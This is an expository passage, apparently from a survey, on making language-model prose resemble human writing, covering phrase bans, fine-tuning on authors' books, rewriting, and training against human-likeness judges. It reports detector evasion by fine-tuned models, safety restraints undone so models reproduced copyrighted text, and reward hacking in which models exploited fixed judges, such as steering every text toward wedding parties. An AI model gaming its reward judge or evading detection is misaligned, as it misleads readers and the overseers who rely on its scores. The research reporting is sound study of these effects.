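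Its effect also depends on the token's initial probability. The same subtraction lowers a probability of 99 per cent only to 93 per cent. Assistants often give one token nearly all the probability, so a mild penalty may barely affect a stock phrase. Reducing 99 per cent to 1 per cent takes a $b$ of about 9.2, which would also reduce the token's probability from 10 per cent to about 0.001 per cent in places where it might be apt.

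Banning a token with probability $p$ multiplies the probability of every other token by $1/(1-p)$. If a model calls its heroine Elara 60 per cent of the time and uses its second choice 20 per cent of the time, banning "Elara" raises the second choice to 50 per cent. Jang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they banned an answer by instruction. GPT-4o chose 42 in 78 per cent of calls when asked for a random number from 1 to 100, and chose 37 in 52 per cent of calls when told not to pick 42.

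Blocking a word is also difficult because a token is often only part of a word. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model might write as "cat" followed by "atonic". Blocking the first token also blocks "cat" and every other word that starts with that token. Adjusting token scores is more selective than removing a whole style direction from a model's activations, but it is still too crude for phrases.

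### Backtracking over banned phrases

Paech and colleagues' program checks the text after each token but intervenes only when a banned phrase is complete, so it doesn't block the phrase's words elsewhere. It then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and has the model continue from there. It can also match patterns such as "it's not X, it's Y".

The ban can be partial. A strength setting $s$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the probability of a banned phrase's first token by $10^{-10s}$. In one example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 while the next candidate, "mural", has 0.0005. A strength of 0.2 lowers "tapestry" to 0.0099, which is still about twenty times the probability of "mural". The program discards "mural" as too unlikely, so the model writes "tapestry". At a strength of 0.4, the program removed about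 90 per cent of banned phrases from ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt required them.

To build the list of banned phrases, the researchers had each model write 2,000 stories and compared the frequencies of words and phrases with those in human writing. Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people do. At full strength, backtracking removed every occurrence of 8,000 banned patterns, and another language model rated the stories slightly better than before. Blocking the first tokens of the same patterns reduced the rating from 68 to 28 out of 100. Backtracking makes the model keep rewriting, which slowed generation by 69 per cent with 1,000 patterns and 96 per cent with 8,000.

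Targeted preference training avoids this drawback by building the change into the weights. Each time the program backtracks, it saves the text so far, the rejected token and several acceptable alternatives. For example, the text might be "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token "Elara" and the alternatives "Nadia" and "Freya". Training raises the alternatives' scores until they exceed the rejected token's by a set margin. A penalty keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values.

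For Gemma, this removed 92 per cent of banned patterns with a list of 2,000 and 83 per cent with a list of 8,000, and the quality rating stayed within about a point of the original. Standard DPO on the same examples removed 81 to 82 per cent, but it lowered the quality rating by 5 to 13 points and made vocabulary less varied. Llama 3.3 70B was easier to damage, so the researchers trained only its last layer, which removed 66 per cent.

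This is good evidence of fine-grained control over a list of phrases, but weaker evidence of human-likeness, because Paech and colleagues did not test the stories on human readers or detectors. Their measure of success also gives higher scores for removing a phrase completely, even if people sometimes use it. The alternatives come from the model's own predictions, so a princess who would have been called Elara gets another name that the model tends to produce.

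### The em-dash

In November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would stop using em-dashes if users told it to in their custom instructions, which apply to all their conversations. It had previously ignored such requests, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. Digital Trends warned that asking in an ordinary message might still not work.

Less than a year later, leading models used few em-dashes even by default. Druck's *AI Tells* (2026) compared about 10,000 human articles from before ChatGPT with articles by nine models on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra used em-dashes 88 per cent less often than the human writers, while Claude Opus 5 used them about as often as they did. Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026), an update that added Claude Opus 5.5, found that it used 99 per cent fewer than Opus 5.

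Companies have therefore shown that they can make a model drop its well-known habit of using dashes, but not that they can make it use dashes as often as people do. They may never have tried, since readers had come to treat any dash as a sign of a machine. A shortage of dashes across many articles can help a detector identify machine writing, just as the absence of "upon" helped identify Madison as the author of the disputed Federalist papers.

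### "Not X, but Y"

People use some constructions much more in some kinds of writing than in others, so a single target rate would be wrong for most kinds of writing. *Artificial Epanorthosis* counted sentences of the "not X, but Y" family in English texts by three sizes of Claude and by human writers. The models used the construction 33.5 times per 10,000 words in speeches, compared with 14.9 for people. They used it 1.3 times per 10,000 words in informal answers to questions, compared with 8.2 for people. The differences in journalism, argument and three other genres were too small or uncertain to distinguish from chance.

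The two larger differences are also uncertain. Neither would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres. The human speeches were also by people like Jefferson and Lincoln, and the construction may have been more popular in their time than it is now.

The counting program is another weakness. In a check on an Italian version, 82 per cent of the cases it found in model text were genuine, compared with only 17 per cent in human text. If the English program made errors at the same rates, the genuine rates in informal answers would be about 1.1 for the models and 1.4 for people, and most of the underuse would disappear. The overuse in speeches would become much larger, so it is the more believable of the two findings.

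The study then tried several remedies in Italian. The starting rates differ because the tests used different models and prompts.

| Remedy | Uses per 10,000 words before | After |
|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction, speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 |
| One-line instruction, arguments | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| Choosing the best of six drafts | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewriting the draft without the construction | 59.9 | 0.0 |
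| DPO on 570 pairs | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 797 plain answers | 75.4 | 1.7 |

After the instruction, none of the three Claude models used the construction at the human rate, which the study puts at about 14 for speeches and 12 for arguments. The two larger models stopped using it altogether, and the smallest only halved its use. The averages across the three models are close to the human rates only because they combine these results.

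Fine-tuning was more adjustable because it trained an adapter whose effect the researcher could scale up or down. At three quarters of full strength, the model used the construction 12.3 times per 10,000 words in arguments, almost exactly the human rate, but never used it in speeches. At a quarter of full strength, its rate in promotional texts rose from 68.5 to 96.0. Each of these figures comes from only twelve texts, and the human rate for arguments comes from a single author, the eighteenth-century writer Cesare Beccaria. The experiment shows that the right setting for one genre can be wrong for another.

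A model could match the human rate and still use the construction where it isn't needed. *Not X, but When* found that five commercial models used the Mandarin version 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did. It classified 307 of the models' uses, 45.9 per cent as needed in context and 52.8 per cent as correct but unnecessary. A third of the 33 human uses were also unnecessary.

These figures imply that deleting the unnecessary uses would not bring the models down to the human rate. If 45.9 per cent of each model's uses were needed, those alone would occur at 1.1 to 4.2 times the rate of all human uses. The estimate is rough because the people and the models answered different prompts. One possible reason for the difference is that models raise more possible misunderstandings, which then need correcting. If so, matching the human rate would mean changing what the models say as well as how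 they phrase it.

Readers may disagree about which uses of a word are bad. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), two researchers judged 1,000 uses of "rather than" in papers on language technology. One found 91 of them annoying and the other 66, but only 19 annoyed both. A program that removed only the annoying uses would therefore have to be tailored to a particular reader.

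### Whether new habits replace the old ones

In principle, correcting one habit at a time can bring a model closer to human writing. Suppose that a phrase appears in 25 per cent of a model's texts and 5 per cent of human ones. A developer reduces the model's rate to 5 per cent by making texts with the phrase a fifth as likely and all other texts 0.95/0.75 times as likely. On average, the log-probability that the model gives to a human text then changes by

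$$0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.25}+0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.75}\approx 0.14\text{ nats}.$$

The change is positive, so human texts have become more probable under the model. This is true for any correction of this kind that stops at the human rate, even if it makes some other habit more common. A complete ban does not guarantee this, because the model could then never produce the 5 per cent of human texts that contain the phrase.

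In practice, corrections can overshoot, as they did with em-dashes, and a new version of a model differs from the old one in many other ways. The best evidence on the overall result comes from Graphite, a marketing agency that sells search optimisation and employs Druck. Graphite asked the models to write ordinary articles, not to imitate people, so its counts describe their default style rather than the best imitation they could produce. Wu and colleagues, who reviewed the research up to October 2026, found few comparable measurements of the newest models.

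Researchers looked for words, phrases and patterns that a model uses at least twice as often as people do. GPT-6 Astra had about 3,700 of them, slightly more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 45 per cent of all the items found appeared in both models. Astra used a group of well-known AI expressions 29 per cent less often than human writers, but it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as they did. Its overall choice of words was 8 per cent further from human writing than Sol's.

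Claude's choice of words moved closer to human writing between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 (see the section on classifiers). But on 9,974 matched topics, Opus 5.5 had 2,548 overused items, only 4 per cent fewer than the 2,666 in Opus 5. Some habits had faded while others had grown. Opus 5.5 wrote "is genuinely" one twenty-sixth as often as Opus 5, but "can help you" eight times as often.

The number of overused items is a crude measure. A phrase that falls from 100 times the human rate to three times still counts, so a model can improve a great deal without its total changing much. One person who wrote 10,000 articles would also have many favourite phrases, and counting them would show how many of the 2,548 go beyond one person's normal habits.

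In an experiment by Zamaraeva and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, then revised them in response to a critical review. In papers based on 2026 abstracts, revision reduced "rather than" from 2.24 to 1.89 uses per thousand words but increased "X, not Y" from 1.42 to 1.94, so the two together became more common. No prompt had mentioned either construction, so the experiment did not test the effect of banning them. The model seldom replaced one with the other in the same sentence, so most of the new uses of "X, not Y" appeared elsewhere.

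Their conjectured explanation is that both constructions let a writer seem careful by naming a stronger claim and declining to make it, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". If training rewards seeming careful, suppressing one phrase would not remove the reason for using it. An older dataset offers some support for this explanation. Models from 2023 instructed to be honest had 34 per cent higher odds of using "not X but Y" than models instructed to be helpful, and 32 per cent lower odds of using "not only X but Y".

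On this evidence, removing well-known habits one by one does not reliably make a model's writing more human. GPT stopped using em-dashes, but its writing moved slightly further from human text, while Claude's moved closer even though it used nearly as many overused expressions as before. A direct test would ban a list of phrases and then compare the rest of the model's writing with human text. Paech and colleagues built tools that could do this, but their suppression figures cover only the banned patterns.

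How often humans use a given phrase is also changing. Zamaraeva and colleagues found "rather than" seven times as often in the 2026 papers they examined as in papers from 2019, probably in part because many of the authors wrote with a model's help. A developer who wants to match human writing therefore has to decide whether to include people who write with chatbots.

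## Training on human writing

Fine-tuning a chatbot on human text can remove most of the features that commercial detectors recognise in its prose, and fine-tuning one to imitate a single author typically costs less than $100. This produces a specialised model, though, and it is unclear whether one model can write like a person and still do an assistant's ordinary work.

### Why imitation needs no self-perception

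When a model trains on human text, every token the author wrote is a target. Training tries to minimise the loss, which is the model's average surprise at the human tokens:

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Suppose that at some point in a sentence people write "mix" 95 per cent of the time and "tapestry" 5 per cent of the time, while the model gives "tapestry" a probability of 30 per cent. Its average loss there is

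$$-0.95\ln 0.70-0.05\ln 0.30\approx 0.40\text{ nats}.$$

If the model lowers the probability of "tapestry" to 5 per cent, the human rate, the loss falls to 0.20. At 1 per cent the loss rises again to 0.24, and at zero it is infinite, because the model gives no probability to a word that people sometimes use. The loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals the human one, so, unlike a ban, it does not push the model below the human rate.

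Training corrects a model's overuse of a word through many small adjustments. Each human example that uses "tapestry" raises that word's score in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for it, and each example that uses "mix" instead lowers the score in proportion to $p$. If 5 of 100 human examples use "tapestry" and the rest use "mix", then at $p=0.3$ they raise the score by 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 units and lower it by 95 × 0.3 = 28.5, so the word becomes less likely. At $p=0.05$, both totals are 4.75 and the word's probability stops changing.

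Training on human writing can correct a model's overuse of a word without the model having to detect it, because the training texts use the word as often as people do. The same procedure will teach a model to imitate any text it is trained on, including a chatbot's answers.

### What still goes wrong

Minimising the loss pushes the model towards the word frequencies in the training texts, which may differ from the author's usual frequencies if there is too little text. A word that a novelist uses once in 50,000 words has about a 20 per cent chance of being absent from an 80,000-word book. If it is absent, training on that book would make the model less likely to use the word where the novelist might have. Training on the same book several times can also make the model memorise sentences.

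The training texts may also be the wrong kind of writing. *When Detection Fails* fine-tuned GPT-4o on tweets about random topics and had it write about controversial ones, such as Brexit and abortion. The original model used more hashtags than people did. The fine-tuned one used fewer, by a similar margin, possibly because people use more hashtags when they argue about politics.

Errors also build up in long texts. Suppose the total variation distance between the model's next-token distribution and the human one is never more than 0.001. The distance between whole texts of $n$ tokens can then be as large as $1-0.999^n$, which is about 0.10 for 100 tokens and 0.63 for 1,000. It is this large if, at every step, the model gives a total probability of 0.001 to tokens that no person would write there. After such a token, the model is continuing a text unlike any in its training, so its next predictions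 may be worse too.

The sampling settings can also undo what the model has learned. Many programs discard unlikely tokens before each draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, such as 90 per cent. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often these rules would discard the token that a human author had used, averaging the results over five open models and over fiction, news and Wikipedia articles.

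Keeping only the ten most likely tokens at each step excluded 18 per cent of the tokens humans chose. Keeping 50, or using nucleus sampling at 90 per cent, excluded about 8 per cent. At the 8 per cent rate, only about 1.5 per cent of 50-token human passages would be possible if the exclusions were independent. The losses fall mostly on content words. In a separate test on GPT-2, keeping ten tokens excluded 42 per cent of the tokens in content words and 12 per cent of those in function words.

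Better training would not solve this. The share of human choices that a rule excluded was close to the share of the model's probability that it discarded, as would be expected even if the model predicted human writing perfectly. Discarding only tokens below a fixed, very low probability reduced the share of human choices excluded to between 4 and 7 per cent. Generating text this way lowered a simple classifier's AUROC by up to 0.14 for one model, but the results for another were mixed.

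Without a probability cut-off, a model can sample any word a human might choose, but it can also sample implausible tokens to which it wrongly gives a little probability. Over a long text, it is likely to sample at least one of these. Developers therefore have to choose between excluding some words that humans would use and risking more errors that build up.

### Fine-tuning on one author's books

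*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the experiment described in the University of Michigan interview in the opening section. The researchers chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. To imitate them, they recruited 28 writers with advanced training, nearly all from American creative writing programmes. For each imitation, the writer received 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of another passage. The writer then wrote up to 450 words from the summary in that style, with no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt.

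The researchers then bought the works of 30 living authors from the list and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o summarised each passage, and for each author the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o to write the passages from their summaries. They kept the test passage out of the training data.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared AI texts with the human imitations without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. To judge style, readers also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer match. To judge quality, they chose the better-written text.

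| Share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI text | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

The paper mainly reports odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. Its odds ratio of 8.16 for the trained writers' judgements of style means that they chose the AI text about 74 per cent of the time. The ratio is the odds of choosing the AI text (0.74/0.26) divided by the odds of choosing the human text (0.26/0.74). The same conversion gives the table's shares for the prompted models. The least certain fine-tuning result is the trained writers' preference for the fine-tuned model's quality, with a 95 per cent range of about 52 to 63 per cent.

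Fine-tuning had an even larger effect on detectors. Pangram flagged 97 per cent of the prompted texts but only one of the 30 fine-tuned texts (3 per cent). GPTZero flagged 91 per cent of the prompted texts and none of the fine-tuned ones. With so few fine-tuned texts, Pangram's true rate for them could be as high as 17 per cent, but the fall from 97 per cent is still far too large to be chance.

The median cost was $81 per author, including $3 to generate 100,000 words. At the rates the researchers paid, a human writer would earn $25,000 for that many words, although the machine text would need much more editing to become a book. The amount of training text made little difference to readers' preferences across the 30 authors, even though the researchers had 22 books by Haruki Murakami and only two by Tony Tulathimutte.

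The comparison with human writers was uneven. The fine-tuned models had trained on an author's collected works, whereas the writers received 20 passages. GPT-4o also corrected grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned texts before anyone judged them, and the researchers replaced outputs that copied the original or left out part of the summary. The raw output would probably have scored lower for quality. The detectors still missed nearly all of the edited texts, which is more striking because an ordinary chatbot had edited them.

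Readers chose the AI text over the human one 74 or 80 per cent of the time, so they could evidently perceive some difference. The texts were therefore not strictly indistinguishable. The human texts were also imitations, so a stricter test would compare the model's work with an unpublished page by the author being imitated.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) interviewed 21 of the trained writers after telling them they had preferred AI texts. Many said they could no longer confidently distinguish good AI writing from human writing. The paper also reports that the trained writers preferred human text in 82.7 per cent of cases before fine-tuning and AI text in 62 per cent afterwards. These figures match the quality results in the table if each case is the majority verdict of three judges.

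A 450-word passage written from a detailed summary does not test whether a model can sustain a plot, a character or an argument for the length of a book. Repeated habits are also harder to notice in so short a passage. A reader of a whole novel might notice that every chapter ends with the same kind of image, but each fine-tuned model in this experiment contributed only one passage.

### Training a model to rewrite machine text

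The same loss can train a model to turn machine text into human text, if each training example pairs a machine-written passage with a human one of the same content. In *Please Make it Sound like Human* (Paneru, 2026), two Llama models rewrote human passages in a formal style, which produced 25,140 training pairs. Paneru then fine-tuned other models to recover the human version from the machine one, and compared their output with the human originals on 11 features.

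The main comparison was between BART-large, a 406-million-parameter model originally trained to restore damaged text, and Mistral-7B, an assistant about 17 times as large. The table shows five of the features.

| Average per passage | Machine input | BART-large | Mistral-7B | Human original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 41.8 | 46.3 | 77.9 | 50.8 |
| Letters per word | 5.84 | 5.09 | 5.16 | 5.09 |
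| Commas | 3.38 | 2.58 | 4.43 | 2.66 |
| Contractions | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Variance of sentence length | 18.4 | 46.9 | 56.5 | 37.1 |

Paneru scored the change in each feature as

$$\text{shift}=\frac{\text{output}-\text{machine input}}{\text{human original}-\text{machine input}},$$

so that 0 means no change and 1 means an exact match with the human average. Mistral's average shift was 1.28 and BART's was 0.83. Treating a larger shift as better would make Mistral the winner, but it overshot the human average on several features and moved commas in the wrong direction. BART was closer to the human average on most of them.

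Paneru attributes BART's success partly to its original training, which consisted of restoring damaged text, a task similar to this one. BART-large was also trained much more, with five passes through all the pairs, whereas Mistral's training updated only an adapter and used at most 4,000 examples. More training might have corrected some of Mistral's errors.

The contraction result is partly an artefact, because the Llama models were prompted to avoid contractions when producing the machine versions. The rewriters therefore learned to undo the effect of that instruction as well as the models' natural tendency. The evaluation didn't use readers or detectors to judge the results. It relied mainly on similarity to the human originals and on averages, which don't show whether the output varies as much as human writing.

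Rewriting can also change the meaning of a text. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a rewriter on 11,757 pairs and found that its output looked more human to detectors as its meaning drifted further from the input's.

### How much human writing is enough

Ponde and colleagues use a mathematical model in which a text's content is fixed and each sentence has a limited set of acceptable phrasings. A program repeatedly picks a sentence and replaces it with one of its phrasings, choosing some more often than others. After enough replacements, the probability of each version of the text depends only on how the program chooses, not on the original wording. Making those choices match a person's requires samples of human writing.

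How much human writing is needed to train a model to write like people depends on what one assumes about people. In the simpler case, a language model gives each version $y$ a probability $\pi(y)$, and the human probability is proportional to $\pi(y)^{\beta}$, with the same $\beta$ for every subject. Only $\beta$ has to be estimated, and the number of human texts that is enough to bring the total variation distance between the trained model's distribution and the human one below $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$.

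This assumption is hard to reconcile with what researchers have found about models' habits. Changing $\beta$, like changing the temperature, can strengthen or weaken a preference but never reverse it. If the language model prefers "tapestry" where people prefer "mix", no value of $\beta$ that the theory allows will make it prefer "mix". The assumption is more plausible for a base model, whose rates are closer to human ones, but Ponde and colleagues note that training on human text does not guarantee it.

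Without the assumption, the number of human texts the guarantee requires also grows with the number of possible versions. A ten-sentence text with five acceptable phrasings per sentence has $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, versions. The human texts would also all have to express the same content, and nobody has millions of such texts.

These amounts are guaranteed to be enough if the theory's other assumptions hold, but less may be enough in practice. A real model can apply what it learns from one sentence to many others, which the second version of the theory doesn't allow for. That may be why a few books changed GPT-4o's style so much. The theory also keeps the number and order of sentences fixed, although people differ in these too. The paper includes no experiments.

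Even in the simpler case, the number of human samples the writer needs is proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. Chakraborty and colleagues found the same rate for the number of machine samples a detector needs. At a distance of $\epsilon = 0.05$, a detector would need some multiple of 400 texts, which a busy social media account could easily supply.

### Why social media posts gave a different result

Fine-tuning was much less successful in the experiment by Pagan and colleagues, where it made some models' social media replies easier to detect. The main reason is probably that the researchers trained a new classifier on the output of each set-up, so it could learn whatever habits remained. Pangram and GPTZero were presumably not trained on text from the models fine-tuned on novelists' work, and may have relied on habits that fine-tuning had removed.

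*When Detection Fails* used both kinds of judge on the same tweets. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge | Accuracy on GPT-4o | Accuracy on fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the model's output | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| People | 61.2% | 53.9% |

Fine-tuning on 2,000 tweets removed all the difference GPTZero could detect between the model's tweets and human ones. It removed much of the difference the trained classifier could detect, but a good deal remained. The remaining habits were specific to each fine-tuned model. A classifier trained on the original GPT-4o's tweets was right only about half the time on the fine-tuned version's tweets, and even a classifier trained on tweets from a closely related fine-tuned model did worse than one trained on the model's own.

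The starting points also differed. Pagan and colleagues added fine-tuning on top of their most detailed prompts, so there was less left for it to improve. Four of their nine models were base models, which had no assistant style to remove. Fine-tuning was most likely to harm these models, while it tended to help the assistants.

Model size may have mattered too, since most of the models in that experiment were small. In *When Detection Fails*, the trained classifier was right 84 per cent of the time on text from a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, 80 per cent for one with 8 billion and 72 per cent for GPT-4o. Pagan and colleagues' best set-ups mostly gave results between 75 and 85 per cent, so the two experiments differ less in how human the final texts were than in how much fine-tuning contributed.

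The models fine-tuned on novelists' work have not been tested against a classifier trained on their own output. Thirty texts in thirty different styles are too few to train a good one, but each model could easily write thousands more. Because these passages would be several hundred words long instead of one-sentence replies, the classifier would have much more evidence and might do considerably better than Pangram.

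### What an assistant loses

Training a model to continue human text well may make it worse at answering questions. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jindal and colleagues, which found that further training on ordinary text significantly reduced an assistant's ability to follow instructions. This is consistent with the training loss, which depends only on how well the model predicts the next token, whether or not the text is true, relevant or polite. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured only their models' literary passages, so it is unknown how much of its general ability GPT-4o kept.

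Fine-tuning on books can also undo some of the restraints that post-training adds. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on Murakami's novels. The models then reproduced passages from copyrighted books by more than 30 other authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced no more than 26 words in a row. Afterward, some exact copies exceeded 460 words. Fine-tuning on machine-written stories had much less effect.

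Llama 3.1 405B helps explain why, because both its base and assistant versions are public. The base model reproduced a lot of memorised text, while the assistant reproduced almost none. Fine-tuning the assistant on Murakami recovered most of the memorised text, so post-training had hidden it without removing it.

Something similar may be true of style. If post-training suppresses the base model's more human patterns but leaves them in the weights, fine-tuning has to restore them rather than teach them. This would explain why 2,000 tweets had such a large effect and why imitations were no better for authors with more books. A 2025 experiment also suggests this: Morris trained a small addition to the weights of an OpenAI assistant on ordinary text, and the model behaved much like a base model again.

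An adapter of this kind could be a practical way to keep both behaviours, because it leaves the original weights unchanged. A program can attach it when the model has to write like a person and remove it when the model has to answer a question. The experiment with novelists divided the work in a similar way between separate copies of the model. Ordinary GPT-4o prepared the summaries and corrected the results, and the fine-tuned copies wrote the prose.

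Combining the two in a single set of weights is harder, since the model would have to decide from the prompt how to write. The loss allows this in principle, because a model can learn one distribution for story requests and another for advice requests. But training for one situation can affect others. OpenAI found that a reward for its "Nerdy" personality caused mentions of goblins to spread to ordinary conversations.

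Many requests also need both abilities at once. Someone who asks for a cover letter in their own style wants human phrasing, correct facts and a letter that follows their instructions. Switching adapters between requests does not help with that. A useful test would fine-tune an assistant on one person's writing, then measure accuracy and instruction-following in the same texts that judges assess for style.

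## Training against a judge of human-likeness

A separate program, called a judge, can compensate for flaws that a language model does not detect in its own writing. The model writes a text, the judge scores how human it seems, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring texts more likely. Unlike fine-tuning, which corrects the model's predictions on text written by people, this method trains the model on its own output, including the errors that build up as it writes. It depends on a judge that can distinguish human from machine writing, even as the model changes.

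### The best possible judge

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) proposed training two neural networks against each other, an arrangement called a generative adversarial network, or GAN. The generator produces examples, such as images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an example is real. The paper compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

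Suppose that half of the texts the judge sees are human. If people write a certain passage with probability $p_{\text{human}}$ and the model writes it with probability $p_{\text{model}}$, the best possible judge gives it the score

$$D^*=\frac{p_{\text{human}}}{p_{\text{human}}+p_{\text{model}}}.$$

If a person would write a passage with probability 0.02 and the model would write it with probability 0.08, the passage scores 0.2, because people wrote two of every ten copies that the judge sees. If both probabilities were 0.05, the score would be 0.5.

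Training raises the average log-probability that the judge gives to the correct label, and changes the generator to lower the same quantity. Against the best judge, the generator's loss is

$$C=-\ln 4+2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{human}},p_{\text{model}}).$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest only when they match exactly. The judge then gives every text a score of 0.5, and no other detector can do better than guessing.

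This objective depends on how often a model uses a phrase, unlike the objective in ordinary preference training. Suppose that 5 per cent of human texts contain a phrase, and that the judge's verdict depends only on whether a text contains it.

| Share of the model's texts with the phrase | Score with the phrase | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.83 | 0.49 |

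Training against a judge of human-likeness rewards a model for leaving out phrases it uses more often than humans do and for including phrases it uses less often. A judge trained on thousands of texts can learn how often humans and the model use each phrase, which can't be determined from a single draft. After training, the model can write without the judge.

The proof assumes that the networks can represent any distribution and that the judge reaches its best possible performance after every change to the generator. Goodfellow and his colleagues acknowledge that neither condition is guaranteed for real networks.

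### Why text was difficult

A judge of images can show the generator how to improve, for example by making a pixel slightly brighter. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) explained why this fails for text. Tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so a slight change to "tapestry" usually doesn't correspond to any other word. The judge also scores only finished texts, so the generator can't tell which words affected the score.

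SeqGAN first trains a generator on ordinary next-token prediction, then alternates between training the generator and training the judge. In this second stage, the generator learns by reinforcement learning, with the judge's score for the finished text as the reward. To estimate the value of a token, the program completes the text several times from that point and averages the scores. Training then makes tokens with high averages more likely.

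SeqGAN and its successors seemed to produce better text than ordinary training did. But *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that the usual tests ignored variety. One test used text from a known artificial source and measured how improbable each model's output was under that source. Lower scores were better, so a model that repeated one very probable sequence would have done well. SeqGAN scored 8.74 and an ordinary model 9.40. Lowering the ordinary model's temperature to 0.4 improved its score to 5.50, while the best of four adversarial models scored 6.91.

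Caccia and colleagues compared quality and variety together over a range of temperatures and found that ordinary training did better than the adversarial methods, even though they had tried six times as many settings for their own GAN. They also found that most of the published programs were prone to extreme mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of output. *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) later narrowed the gap between adversarial and ordinary training.

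Generators in that period were small networks that often wrote incoherent sentences. Current models are fluent before adversarial training begins, so the judge can respond to subtler differences from the start. This may help explain why the method has become more useful.

### Human-likeness as a reward

In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) combined a discriminator with a judge of quality. They began with a small Llama assistant fine-tuned on a collection of 25,000 human stories from Reddit. The judge, a language model, compared each new story with a human story on the same prompt. If the new story won, its reward was the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person had written it, and otherwise the reward was zero.

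With GPT-5.5 as the final judge, the model's win rate against human stories rose from 2 to 22 per cent. Training on the quality judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate but made the stories more alike. More than half had an ominous tone and 30 per cent were overwritten, compared with 10 per cent and almost none of the human stories. Adding the discriminator made the stories more varied and closer to human ones on 15 features such as genre, tone and pacing. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting point worked less well, probably because that penalty compares token probabilities, while tone is a property of the whole story.

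The discriminator read short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full text instead, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training. The results are therefore good evidence that training against a judge can correct a model's themes and tone, but weak evidence that it can correct individual words, because a story could match human ones on all 15 features and still overuse "tapestry".

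Training on poetry gave a similar result for quality. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained one model as both poet and critic. The critic compared a poem by the model with one by an expert, and had to pick the expert's or declare a tie. Once the model writes as well as the expert, a critic that sees only one poem has to guess, which makes the reward random. Comparing pairs and allowing ties made training more stable. GPT-5 chose the model's poem 25 per cent of the time, compared with 5.9 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. It judged literary quality and fit to the prompt, so the result does not show whether the poems seemed human.

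*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* tested human-likeness more directly. A small model learned to reply as a particular person would, and a much larger language model judged each reply against the person's real one, on a scale from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the model's reply clearly is). Then 360 people tried to pick the real reply from pairs. Each result below is based on 600 of their judgements.

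| Training | Model's reply chosen, chat | Model's reply chosen, Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 49% | 41% |
| Then a reward for similar content | 50% | 52% |
| Then a reward for human-likeness | 57% | 50% |

The uncertainty is about 5 or 6 percentage points either way. In chat, fine-tuning alone had already brought people's accuracy close to chance, and the human-likeness reward pushed it below chance. On Reddit, the human-likeness reward helped, but so did the reward for similar content. People were also fairly weak judges, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 was at least as accurate in most conditions. Replies that people could not identify as the model's may therefore still have differed from human ones.

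### Fixed judges and retrained judges

A model trained against a fixed judge can raise its score by exploiting the judge's mistakes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an early case at OpenAI, where a team trained a GPT model to write text that a reward model would rate as positive. The reward model gave especially high scores to text about wedding parties, and the GPT model learned to steer towards a wedding party whatever the prompt.

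In preliminary experiments for *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, the model learned to write replies that the judge scored as much more human than the real ones. The researchers then gave no extra reward for scores above 5. A score of 4 favors neither reply, so the model still earned more reward for seeming slightly more human than the person, which may be why people chose its chat replies more than half the time.

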